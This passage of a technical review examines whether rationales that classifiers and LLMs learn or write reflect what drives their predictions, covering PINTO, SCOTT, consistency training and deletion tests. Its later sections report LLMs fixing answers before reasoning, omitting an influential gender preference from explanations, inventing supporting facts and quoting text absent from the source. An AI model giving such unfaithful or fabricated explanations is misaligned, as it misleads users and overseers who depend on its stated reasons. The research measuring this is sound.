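Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this more directly. They trained an encoder to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, using the label loss plus λ times an explanation loss. They scored the input words with attribution methods that the training had not targeted. If the classifier really relied more on the human-highlighted words, those methods should also have ranked these words higher.

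The last four columns of the table show how well each method's ranking matches the human highlights. A random ranking would score 50. Attention refers to the top layer only. Rollout combines attention across all the layers, and ALTI and DecompX also trace information through the whole network. The F1 scores are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | F1, same dataset | F1, longer film reviews | Attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX |
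|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention guided, losses added | 94.3 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Attention guided, loss capped | 94.5 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout guided, loss capped | 91.1 | 89.6 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

Guiding attention more than doubled its match with the human highlights, but the rollout and DecompX scores did not change. Training had adjusted the encoder's top layer to satisfy the loss and left most of the computation below it unchanged. A network trained on the explanation loss alone, without any labels, reached an attention score of 89.0, so a model can highlight the right words without having learned to classify.

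The last two rows come from a stricter procedure, which minimises the label loss subject to

L_expl ≤ b

with the cap b set close to the lowest explanation loss the network can reach. Capping the loss on rollout, which covers every layer, changed the scores of all the methods. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier had come to rely more on the highlighted words, though still indirect, since every score in the table measures agreement with humans. It cost 3.3 points of F1 on the original dataset. With a cap on a gradient-based method, F1 on the longer reviews fell to 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

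Adding the losses raised F1 on the longer reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer runs scored poorly. Ferreira and colleagues found little sign that the models relied more on the words in the human rationales, so the gain must have had another cause. A developer who saw the higher score and the better highlights would probably still credit the rationales.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, kept attribution scores out of the loss so that the classifier couldn't learn to manipulate them. They trained it to respond more strongly to the human rationale than to random words from the same text. With g as the logit for the correct label, the extra loss is

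L_contrast = −log [ exp g(rationale) / Σⱼ exp g(selection j) ]

where the sum covers the human rationale and a few random selections. If the rationale gets a logit of 3 and two random selections get 1 and 0, the loss is 0.17. If all three get the same logit, it is 1.10.

Resck and colleagues tried three classifiers on three datasets and explained their predictions with LIME. Plausibility, or agreement with human highlights, improved in all nine cases, but comprehensiveness fell in six. For DistilBERT on HateXplain, plausibility rose by 1.1 points, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. Results with SHAP were similar. Sufficiency improved in seven cases, by as much as 0.40, but the method partly guarantees this, because training on short fragments should make the classifier more confident about any short fragment. The researchers also picked the nine models by eye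 from their test results, so the gains may be overstated. They describe faithfulness as preserved. The results don't support a stronger claim, because comprehensiveness fell slightly and the gain in sufficiency was partly built in.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) expected the rationales that help a classifier most to be those with good sufficiency for an ordinary classifier. They guided the top layer's attention towards human rationales on 14 tasks, with three runs of each. Average F1 improved on 6 tasks for BERT and 8 for ModernBERT, a newer encoder. The improvement was consistent across runs on 5 of BERT's 6 tasks but only 2 of ModernBERT's 8. BERT's F1 rose by 14% on recognising arguments about new topics and by 1% on familiar ones.

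Sufficiency did not predict any of this. The correlation for BERT had the expected sign but was far from significant, and for the other models it was weak or absent. BERT's individual predictions tended to be more accurate where the rationale was less sufficient. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly measures how the surrounding words interact with the rationale. They did not test whether the guided models' explanations had become more faithful.

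### Scrambled rationales

Accuracy can improve without the classifier relying more on the rationale's words, so the gains of text-generating students also need re-examining. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) changed the rationales in various ways before training. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a rationale written as step-by-step reasoning.) An LLM given the correct answers wrote the rationales for three question-answering datasets. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2, one of the three students.

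| What the student learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Label, then 15 key words of the rationale | 71.3% | 74.9% | 71.3% |
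| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8% | 60.0% | 59.9% |

Wadhwa and colleagues found that putting the label before the rationale worked better than putting it after, for all three student models on all three datasets. A student trained this way answers before it writes any reasons, so reasoning at test time can't explain the gain from training on rationales. Scrambling the words of each rationale made almost no difference. When they masked random words instead, some of the gain remained until they had masked more than 60% of the words.

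When the rationale came before the answer, scrambling it cut accuracy on QuaRel to 32.9%. This is weak evidence that coherent reasons matter, because QuaRel's questions have two options, and a score so far below 50% means the student must often have failed to give a valid answer. Students trained on heavily masked rationales had a similar problem and often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

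The scrambled words still carry information. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the key words include "strength", "throw" and "faster". A student that learns to predict "strength" from this question and its answer has to connect bodybuilders with strength, whatever the word order. Words that merely resembled the label gave almost no gain, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Words that people picked as important also helped less than those picked by integrated gradients. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 67.1% with the human-picked words and 71.3% with those picked by integrated gradients.

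### Random words and harmful reasons

*Regularization Through Reasoning*, an Amazon study, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six datasets to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Adding explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. Random words also improved classification in the study.

For the naturalness ratings, the researchers tested several kinds of random words in place of explanations. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error was 0.0179 with labels only and 0.0124 with real explanations. Random words from the explanations' own vocabulary gave 0.0154, a little under half of the improvement. Random dictionary words gave 0.0168, with no benefit on some test sets. The model therefore learned something from real explanations that it did not learn from random words. But the same LLMs produced both the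 ratings and the explanations, so the explanations may have helped mainly by showing how those LLMs rate conversations. It is also unclear how far the random-word effect extends, since the label-like words in the previous experiment had so little effect.

Coherent rationales can also reduce accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaMA-2 model to write GPT-3.5's rationale before the answer. Compared with training on labels alone, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Replacing the rationales with blank sequences of the same length removed the harm, so the harm came from the rationales' content.

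Zhu and colleagues then examined 100 questions that only the label-trained model had answered correctly. In 75, the rationale was illogical or irrelevant. For example, the rationale-writing model classified a news story about a Sun Microsystems conference as business instead of technology after writing a rationale about the company's decisions. In another 23, the rationale only restated the problem. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, so answers written after a rationale do at least tend to be consistent with it.

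The paper also reports that rationales improved "reliability" on 12 tasks. Here, "reliability" means calibration (answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time), not whether the rationales explain the answers. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of ten sampled outputs that agreed. Answers can vary more when the model writes a new rationale each time, and part of the improvement may come from this extra variation.

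### Rationales from the wrong text

An older experiment provides evidence that the content of a rationale matters. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained BART, a text-generating model, on 1,000 entailment pairs from e-SNLI to write the label and then the human rationale. In a second version, they shuffled the rationales so that each pair had a well-formed explanation of a different pair. The table shows the effect on accuracy, averaged over five runs.

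| Test pairs | Labels only | Change with real rationales (points) | Change with shuffled rationales (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited by people so that the label changes | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Built to defeat word-matching shortcuts (HANS) | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Common shortcuts suggest the wrong label | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

Real rationales made the model slightly more robust, and shuffled ones made it less robust on every test except HANS, where all the versions scored close to chance. If extra text of any kind helped by preventing overfitting, the shuffled rationales should have helped too. The last row is the least certain, with standard errors of 0.9 and 1.6 points.

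This is consistent with the scrambled-word experiment, where each text kept the words of its own rationale but lost the sentences. Shuffling rationales between pairs attaches intact sentences to the wrong text. Together, the results suggest that a student benefits from words that connect the text to its label and needs little or no grammar to do so. They don't rule out a further benefit from coherent reasons. Wadhwa and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test questions, and a student trained on scrambled rationales might still do worse when a shortcut points to the wrong label.

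The effect on accuracy also depends on what the rationale explains. On commonsense questions, rationales for why the correct option is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while rationales for why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the rationales about wrong options to the same maximum length as those about the correct option did not help.

Real rationales don't reliably improve robustness either. In tests by Ross and colleagues, they often did with 1,000 to a few thousand entailment pairs, but with larger sets of up to 100,000 they made most models rely more on shortcuts. Training a small classifier also makes most sense when labels are plentiful.

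## PINTO and SCOTT: training a model to depend on its rationale

Training on rationales can improve accuracy even if the finished model doesn't use the reasons they give, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "observational equivalence". The same output can come with a rationale that led to the answer or one that merely justifies it, so telling them apart requires an intervention. The paper studies worked examples for LLM prompts, but the argument applies equally to classifiers.

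PINTO and SCOTT make the intervention part of training. Each adds a loss term meant to penalise a model for ignoring its rationale. Both systems answer questions instead of classifying texts, and both mostly use T5. But the added terms require only a probability for each answer, which an encoder can also provide.

### PINTO: less confidence when the rationale is damaged

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) combines two models. GPT-NeoX, an LLM with 20 billion parameters, reads a multiple-choice question and writes a rationale for each option, without access to the correct answer. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then scores each option using the question, the list of options and that option's rationale. Training adjusts only the T5 model.

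Writing one rationale per option guards against label leakage, since a single rationale could reveal which answer the LLM had chosen. In one example, the question is where to put leftover cake. The rationale for "refrigerator" is that it stores food, and the rationale for "oven" is that it bakes cakes. Every option has an argument in its favour, so T5 has to compare them.

The loss has two parts:

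L_std = −Σₐ Q(a) · log P(a | q, R)

L_reg = −Σₐ Q′(a) · log P(a | q, R′), with Q′(a) = (1 − ε) · Q(a) + ε / k

Here q is the question with its k options, R is the set of rationales, and Q(a) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. R′ is a damaged version of the rationales, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target moves towards equal probabilities. With five options and ε = 0.5, the target for the correct option falls from 1 to 0.6, and each wrong option gets 0.1.

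Training damages the rationales in one of two ways, chosen at random for each batch. Masking blocks T5's attention to the rationale, which simulates a model that ignores it. Replacement swaps 30% of the rationale's tokens for random ones, which simulates a model that misreads it.

An example with two labels shows how this discourages a classifier from bypassing the rationale. If ε is 0.4, the target for the correct label is 1 with an intact rationale and 0.8 with a damaged one. A classifier that ignores the rationale must give the same probability in both cases, so the lowest combined loss it can reach is 0.65, at a probability of 0.90. A classifier that responds to the damage can give 1.00 and 0.80, for a loss of 0.50. With the ordinary loss alone, both classifiers could bring their loss close to zero.

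The pressure is limited, though, because the correct label remains the most probable target even when the rationale is missing. A classifier could also reach 0.50 by predicting the label from the post alone and lowering its confidence whenever the rationale looks damaged. Its comprehensiveness would be 0.20, which looks reasonably good, but an intact rationale for the opposite label would not change its prediction.

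### What PINTO's tests found

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which here is how much a rationale improves a separate model's predictions of PINTO's answers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, then LAS. The ordinary loss is L_std alone.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
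| T5, no rationales | 58.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| T5, ordinary loss | 59.5 / 18.8 | 57.1 / 1.5 | 56.7 / 17.0 | 37.5 / 37.9 |
| T5, PINTO with masking only | 60.5 / 17.4 | 59.1 / 1.7 | 58.4 / 13.1 | 37.4 / 34.1 |
| T5, PINTO | 61.7 / 24.2 | 60.9 / 3.4 | 58.9 / 18.0 | 37.8 / 39.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary loss | 74.0 / 29.5 | 62.8 / 2.3 | 69.9 / 26.0 | 53.6 / 50.8 |
| RoBERTa, PINTO | 74.7 / 29.4 | 63.3 / 3.7 | 72.6 / 26.7 | 56.3 / 51.2 |

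With T5, PINTO improved both scores on all four datasets, most clearly on CommonsenseQA. Masking alone lowered LAS on three of the four, although it targets bypass more directly. This may be because a missing rationale is easy to detect, so T5 could learn to change its output when the rationale is missing without relying more on the rationale's content.

The RoBERTa results matter most here because RoBERTa is an encoder. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points, but LAS barely changed on three datasets and rose by 1.4 on the fourth. This is weak evidence that the loss makes an encoder depend more on its rationales.

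LAS is also observational. A rationale can help a second model predict T5's answer just because GPT-NeoX and T5 tend to favour the same option. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stress test with rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for another, randomly chosen question, paired with the original options. On CommonsenseQA, PINTO's accuracy dropped by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for the model trained with the ordinary loss. On OpenBookQA, the drops were 1.55 and 0.35 points.

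The PINTO paper treats the larger drops as a sign of greater faithfulness, which is fair, but the drops are small. With rationales for the wrong question, PINTO still scored about 59.1% on CommonsenseQA, slightly above T5 trained without rationales. Either it was still answering largely from the question, or the mismatched rationales remained useful. The second explanation is plausible for some items, since a rationale for "refrigerator" may mention food storage whatever the question is.

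In another test, human rationales from ECQA raised PINTO's accuracy more than that of the other trained models. This shows that PINTO is sensitive to the rationale, but the sentence order in ECQA's explanations can reveal the answer, so the gain may not come from better reasons.

Dropping the question at random during training is a simpler way to encourage the model to use the rationale. With T5, this raised LAS on CommonsenseQA to 20.4, but accuracy on StrategyQA fell to 51.5%, close to chance.

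### SCOTT: a rationale for a wrong answer must lead to it

PINTO's loss only trains the model to be less confident when its rationale is altered, whereas *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains its student to change its answer. The student, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, writes a rationale and then an answer. GPT-NeoX writes the training rationales and, unlike in PINTO, its prompt includes the correct answer.

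A language model can have the answer and still write an irrelevant rationale. In a sample of 100 GPT-3 rationales, 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. When asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, GPT-NeoX wrote that "the back is not a fruit".

SCOTT therefore selects words that fit the correct answer a* better than a wrong answer a′. For each candidate token t, it computes

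G(t) = log [ P(t | q, a*, earlier tokens) / P(t | q, a′, earlier tokens) ]

and picks the token with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a*, earlier tokens) + G(t)

Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.5 under either answer, while "spine" has 0.3 under the correct answer and 0.1 under the wrong one. "The" scores −0.69 and "spine" scores −1.20 + 1.10, or about −0.11, so the method chooses "spine" even though it is less probable. For the strawberry question, the method produced a rationale about the spine supporting the body. On StrategyQA, human raters judged that 63% of the selected rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% when GPT-NeoX chose the most probable word each time.

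The student's loss again has two parts:

L_factual = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, earlier tokens)

L_counterfactual = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, r′, earlier answer tokens)

The first sum covers the tokens of the normal rationale and the correct answer. For the second sum, GPT-NeoX writes a rationale r′ as though a wrong answer a′ were correct. The student receives r′ as input, and the loss covers only the tokens of a′. For the strawberry question, r′ might say that picking fruit is gentle exercise, and the student would be trained to answer "yes".

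This is a much stronger defence against bypass because the same question now appears with two different answers, and no rule based on the question alone can fit both. With two labels, a model that ignores the rationale does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for a combined loss of 1.39, while a model that follows the rationale can bring the loss close to zero.

The worked example of dilution, where the text's signal was twice the rationale's, shows this effect. If we add a copy of each post with an opposite rationale and the opposite label, the original pushes the text's weight up and the copy pushes it down by the same amount, while both push the rationale's weight up. When the weights start at zero, the text's weight stays there, and an opposite rationale now flips every prediction.

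SCOTT weakens this argument by marking each training example as "[Factual]" or "[Counterfactual]". The marker is meant to avoid confusing the student, but it also indicates when the usual answer will be wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a student could satisfy the second loss without reading r′, by working out the answer from the question and reversing it whenever the counterfactual marker appears. With more than two options, it would have to read r′ to determine which wrong answer to give, but it could still ignore the rationales in examples marked factual.

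### SCOTT's tests and its cost in accuracy

The experiments suggest that students did not rely entirely on the marker. Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each student's own rationale with random ones and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only about 1% for a student trained on human rationales, so that student's answers depended little on its rationales. Accuracy fell more for students trained on SCOTT's selected rationales, and the counterfactual loss made the drop larger still, including on CREAK, a true-or-false dataset.

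Random tokens are a crude intervention, however. *SCOTT* doesn't report the more informative test of inserting a fluent rationale for a wrong answer in factual mode.

Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable across the trained students, with the one trained on human rationales slightly ahead. They suggest that this student kept its shortcuts from question to answer, which often work. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, presumably because they could answer more questions without the rationale. The counterfactual loss improved faithfulness at every size tested. SCOTT also needs more computation, because the teacher computes each word's probability under two answers and the student trains on extra examples.

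### Why neither loss rules out label leakage

Both losses reward a model for responding to its rationale, but neither specifies which part it should respond to. A classifier that relies only on the word "hateful" becomes less confident when masking hides that word, as PINTO's loss requires, and switches labels when the rationale contains "not hateful", as SCOTT's loss requires.

SCOTT's method of selecting words may even increase leakage. The sum of G over a rationale is the logarithm of how many times more probable the rationale is under the correct answer than under the wrong one, so words that give away the answer get high scores. If GPT-NeoX would write "cannot" with a probability of 0.60 for a contradiction and 0.05 for an entailment, the word scores 2.48. "Standing" might be equally probable in both explanations and so score 0, even though the contradiction depends on the fact it states.

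Many of SCOTT's example rationales also end by restating the answer, as in "Thus, Sam Harris does not worship Shiva." The student can copy its answer from that sentence. This doesn't inflate the test score, because the student writes its own rationale without seeing the correct answer. But it remains unclear how the student reached the conclusion, and whether the preceding sentences influenced it.

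The faithfulness score in *SCOTT* cannot detect this. The paper calls the score LAS, but the score is the difference in accuracy with and without the rationale, and it doesn't separate rationales that leak the answer from those that don't.

PINTO generates a rationale for every option, which is a better defence because a stated verdict can't identify the correct option when every option has one. But GPT-NeoX may still write more fluently or specifically for the option it rates most probable, and T5 could learn to pick the best-written rationale.

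A developer could train against leakage by adding rewritten rationales like RORA's to either loss, changing the wording of the verdict but keeping the label the same.

### Consistency training and activation patching

Another approach trains the model's internal states. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, had small generative models write a rationale followed by a claim that a program can check. A simple classifier averages the model's vectors over the rationale's tokens and tries to predict the correct claim from that average. Its error becomes an extra "consistency" loss:

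L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word, L_claim is the loss on the claim, and L_cons is the classifier's loss. If the classifier succeeds, the claim is "decodable" from the rationale's vectors. Decodability is weaker than faithfulness, since the vectors can contain information that the model doesn't use or put into words.

In a synthetic task with eight possible claims, a model trained without L_cons always produced the correct claim, but the classifier scored only 4.69%, compared with 100% after consistency training. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the model trained without L_cons had stopped reading its rationales. But 4.69% is well below the 12.5% expected by chance, which suggests that nobody had trained the classifier for this baseline. If so, the score can't show that the information was missing.

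Activation patching gives better evidence because it intervenes on the model. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sequence whose correct claim is A, and save the vectors at the rationale's positions.
2. Run it on a second sequence, whose correct claim is B, and replace its rationale vectors with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now produces A or B.

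Patching after the first of the model's two layers changed the claim to A in 73% to 89% of cases for models with consistency training, compared with 31% for the baseline. Patching after the second layer never changed the claim, because no later layer could pass the new information to it. Consistency training therefore made the claim depend more on the rationale's vectors, at least in this tiny model, though those vectors had some influence in the baseline too.

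However, the vectors can carry information that the words do not. In a second task, models read a piece of code, wrote an explanation and made 12 claims about matters such as running time. The classifier recovered the correct claims from the explanation's vectors 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without consistency training. Yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms. In one case, the model wrote that a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest element "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", even though its claims about the program were correct.

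This failure is less surprising than it sounds, because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. More usefully, they found that the consistency loss couldn't correct the explanations. Increasing its weight from 1 to 10,000 left their quality unchanged. The loss rewards vectors from which the classifier can read the claim, and the model can put the claim into those vectors directly from the code, whatever explanation it writes.

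These models had two or four layers, or were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. None was an encoder classifier, so the percentages don't carry over. But the gap between vectors and words can arise in any network whose rationale tokens also attend to the input.

### A mask that blocks the direct path

Ananthula and Kumarappan also describe an attention mask that prevents a claim from reading the input directly. It divides the sequence into the input, the explanation and the claims:

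| Tokens | Can attend to |
|---|---|
| Input | Earlier input |
| Explanation | All the input and earlier explanation |
| Claims | Explanation only |

This design lacks FRESH's guarantee, though it looks like a rationale-only one. As in CLARITY, the rationale's vectors can carry information from the rest of the input, and the code task confirmed this. With claims restricted to the explanation, the classifier still scored 100% on a smaller set of claims, and 80% of the model's own claims were correct, yet none of 20 manually checked explanations described the code correctly.

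For the input to affect the prediction only through the explanation's words, the model would have to process the explanation without access to the input, for example by passing the finished text to a separate network.

### Legal rationales that start from the verdict

SCOTT's teacher sees the correct answer, so it may justify that answer instead of reasoning towards it. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, ran into this problem with Chinese criminal cases. Their teacher LLM received the facts and the verdict and wrote a rationale for a smaller model to learn from. With no constraint on the order, the teacher produced "backward, label-first explanations".

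They then required four steps in order: extracting the facts, finding the relevant law, determining the charge and predicting the sentence. The student, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, learned to write these steps and the verdict. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, complete steps and agreement between the steps.

To test the result, legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The counterfactual consistency rate is the share of cases in which the model's predicted law, charge or sentence changed as it should under the legal rules.

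| Model | Counterfactual consistency |
|---|---|
| Before training on the legal cases | 0.43 |
| Trained on ordered rationales | 0.61 |
| Ordered rationales and reinforcement learning | 0.83 |
| Answer-first rationales and reinforcement learning | 0.60 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the ordered prompt, since only the teacher's instructions differed. A model trained on answer-first rationales and then with reinforcement learning was about as responsive as one trained on ordered rationales alone.

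Kang and colleagues take the 0.83 as evidence that the rationales drive the predictions. But the test edits the facts of the case, and the model then writes a new rationale. A model that ignored its rationale and predicted directly from the facts could pass, and so could a classifier that wrote no rationale. The test does measure whether predictions respond to the right evidence, which is valuable. Showing that this response depends on the rationale would require editing the rationale while keeping the facts fixed.

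The original problem also remains with the ordered prompt, because the teacher is still given the verdict and can write a justification for it in the right order. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may be post-hoc.

### What an encoder classifier could borrow

PINTO's loss is the easiest to transfer, and the RoBERTa experiment already used it. For a fused classifier like SHIELD, a developer would blank out or corrupt the rationale in some training examples and soften the labels on those examples. This needs no extra LLM output, but the model could still learn the switch strategy described above.

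SCOTT's counterfactual loss could work better. With x as the post, r as its rationale, y as the correct label and r′ as a fluent rationale for another label y′, the loss would be

L = −log p(y | x, r) − μ · log p(y′ | x, r′)

where μ sets the weight of the counterfactual examples. The LLM would have to write at least two rationales for each training post. The developer should leave out SCOTT's markers, since a two-label classifier could use them to reverse its answer without reading r′.

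Training SHIELD to follow its rationales could reduce accuracy much more than in SCOTT. A classifier that always follows its rationale is wrong whenever the LLM's rationale supports the wrong label. On most of SHIELD's datasets, GPT-3.5 labelled posts less accurately than HateBERT. Unless GPT-3.5's rationales supported the right label more often than its own answers did, SHIELD would lose much of what HateBERT had learned.

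Combining this loss with PINTO's rationale for every label might partly avoid that drawback. The encoder would read a case for "hateful" and a case for "not hateful", then decide which one the post supports, so the LLM would no longer make the decision and the post would still affect the prediction. But swapping the rationales would be a less clear test, because a good classifier should sometimes reject a fluent argument that the post contradicts.

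Consistency training is less useful for encoders. An encoder's tokens attend in both directions, so when one encoder processes the post and the rationale together, the rationale's vectors can contain the label even if its words don't support it. The attention mask has the same weakness unless it also stops the rationale tokens from attending to the post, which makes the system a rationale-only design. Activation patching does work as a test for encoders. But in SHIELD and TARGE, a separate encoder processes the rationale, so replacing that encoder's output vector is the same as swapping the rationale, and swapping the rationale is simpler.

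The legal study's test can be used here unchanged, by editing the post and running the LLM again. The study also gives a reason to withhold the correct label when generating rationales for an encoder. If every training rationale supports the correct label, the encoder learns to rely on rationales completely, but on a new text the LLM doesn't have the label and will sometimes write a rationale for the wrong one.

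## Whether the LLM's rationale reflects the evidence in the text

Even if training like PINTO's or SCOTT's made a classifier always follow its rationale, its predictions could still depend on something the rationale omits, because the omitted factor can influence what the LLM writes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chooses between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. A classifier that read only these explanations and followed them faithfully would inherit the preference for women.

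In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. Deleting the cited evidence can expose an unsound explanation, but finding an omission requires changing parts of the text that the explanation doesn't mention.

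### Answers that come before the reasons

An LLM may settle on an answer before it writes any reasons, even if its prompt asks for the reasons first. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted an LLM after each sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had a model trained to forecast news events answer without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

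*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) identified a direction in the models' internal activations that predicted the final answer before the models began reasoning. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new one.

Predicting an LLM's answer from its activations, without changing them, is weaker evidence. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained simple classifiers on an LLM's activations just before it named a wrong candidate. The classifiers predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time and the LLM's final answer 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. With another model and task, the final answer was easier to predict than the candidate.

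Writing the rationale before the label is no evidence that the rationale produced the label. But even if the LLM's answer was fixed before it wrote the rationale, the rationale may still describe the evidence the LLM used.

### Deleting the passages an LLM cites

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested whether LLMs depend on the evidence they cite. In one task, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra used a clinical trial's protocol, registered before the trial began, to predict whether the trial would finish or stop early. In the other, they estimated the number of participants. Each LLM gave a prediction and up to five pieces of evidence, with a quotation for each.

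Shen compared them with a linear probe, a simple model that adds up weights. Its inputs are named clinical concepts, which a sparse autoencoder detects in a protocol by splitting an LLM's internal vectors into many separate features. For trial completion, the probe uses 162 concepts, and each multiplies the odds of early termination by a fixed factor, such as 1.25 for criteria about tumour stage. The probe's explanation lists the five concepts that contributed most, with the passage where each was most active.

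For 250 protocols per task, Shen deleted the cited passages and ran the same model on the remaining text. Other runs deleted a similar number of random passages of similar length, kept only the cited passages, or kept only the random ones. These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, except that they average the absolute changes in the model's output. The table gives changes in the predicted probability of trial completion and in the natural logarithm of the estimated sample size.

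| Task and model | Cited passages deleted | Random passages deleted | Only cited passages kept | Only random passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.157 |
| Completion, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 0.226 | 0.275 |
| Completion, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 0.140 | 0.174 |
| Sample size, probe | 0.346 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.360 |
| Sample size, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.512 | 0.282 | 0.345 | 0.673 |
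| Sample size, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.442 | 0.244 | 0.363 | 0.679 |

On average, the passages cited by the LLMs did better than random ones on both tests and both tasks, but the margin was small on trial completion. Deleting GPT-5.6-terra's cited evidence moved its prediction by 10.9 points, compared with 9.1 for deleting random text. Among protocols where the two deletions had different effects, deleting random text had the larger effect in 43% for GPT-5.6-terra, 39% for deepseek-v4-flash and 23% for the probe. In 37% of protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability after all its cited evidence was deleted, partly because it used only 14 distinct probabilities, all multiples of 5%.

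The uncited text also strongly influenced predictions of completion. Deleting it changed deepseek-v4-flash's prediction by 0.226, more than deleting the cited passages did. Some of this is expected, since the uncited text is probably much longer, but the probe's prediction changed more when the cited passages were deleted.

The LLMs did much better on sample size. Deleting their cited passages had about 1.8 times the effect of deleting random ones, roughly the same ratio as for the probe. Keeping only the cited passages changed their estimates about half as much as keeping only random ones, a better ratio than the probe's. Perhaps the relevant evidence is easier to point to here, since some descriptions include the trial's statistical assumptions.

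The probe's advantage on trial completion may be overstated. Any instability in an LLM's answers adds to the change measured after deleting either cited or random passages, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. The probe doesn't have this problem because it always gives the same output for the same text. It also reads only the first 512 tokens of a protocol, so some random deletions may have removed text that it never used.

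In a simpler check, 16% to 19% of the LLMs' quotations did not appear in the protocol, even allowing for small differences in wording. The probe's passages were always verbatim, but they could still be poor evidence. In one of Shen's examples, the passage given for the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" is "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

### Removing a news article

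Sarfati and colleagues checked whether a model's written reasoning changes when its forecast does. Their 8-billion-parameter model takes a question and several news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability. They removed one article at a time and averaged three runs for each prompt.

The probability moved by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the unedited prompt. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.215.

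The 23% is a rough figure. Sarfati and colleagues compared the reasoning by word and character overlap, which could miss a short edit that reversed the argument. With only three runs per prompt, some five-point shifts may also be due to chance.

The model was much more likely to cite the evidence it used when the researchers had planted it. When they inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, partly because one mention in three runs was enough to count as citing the article. Still, a test that uses only conspicuous planted evidence could make a rationale look more complete than it is.

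### Self-explanations and SHAP

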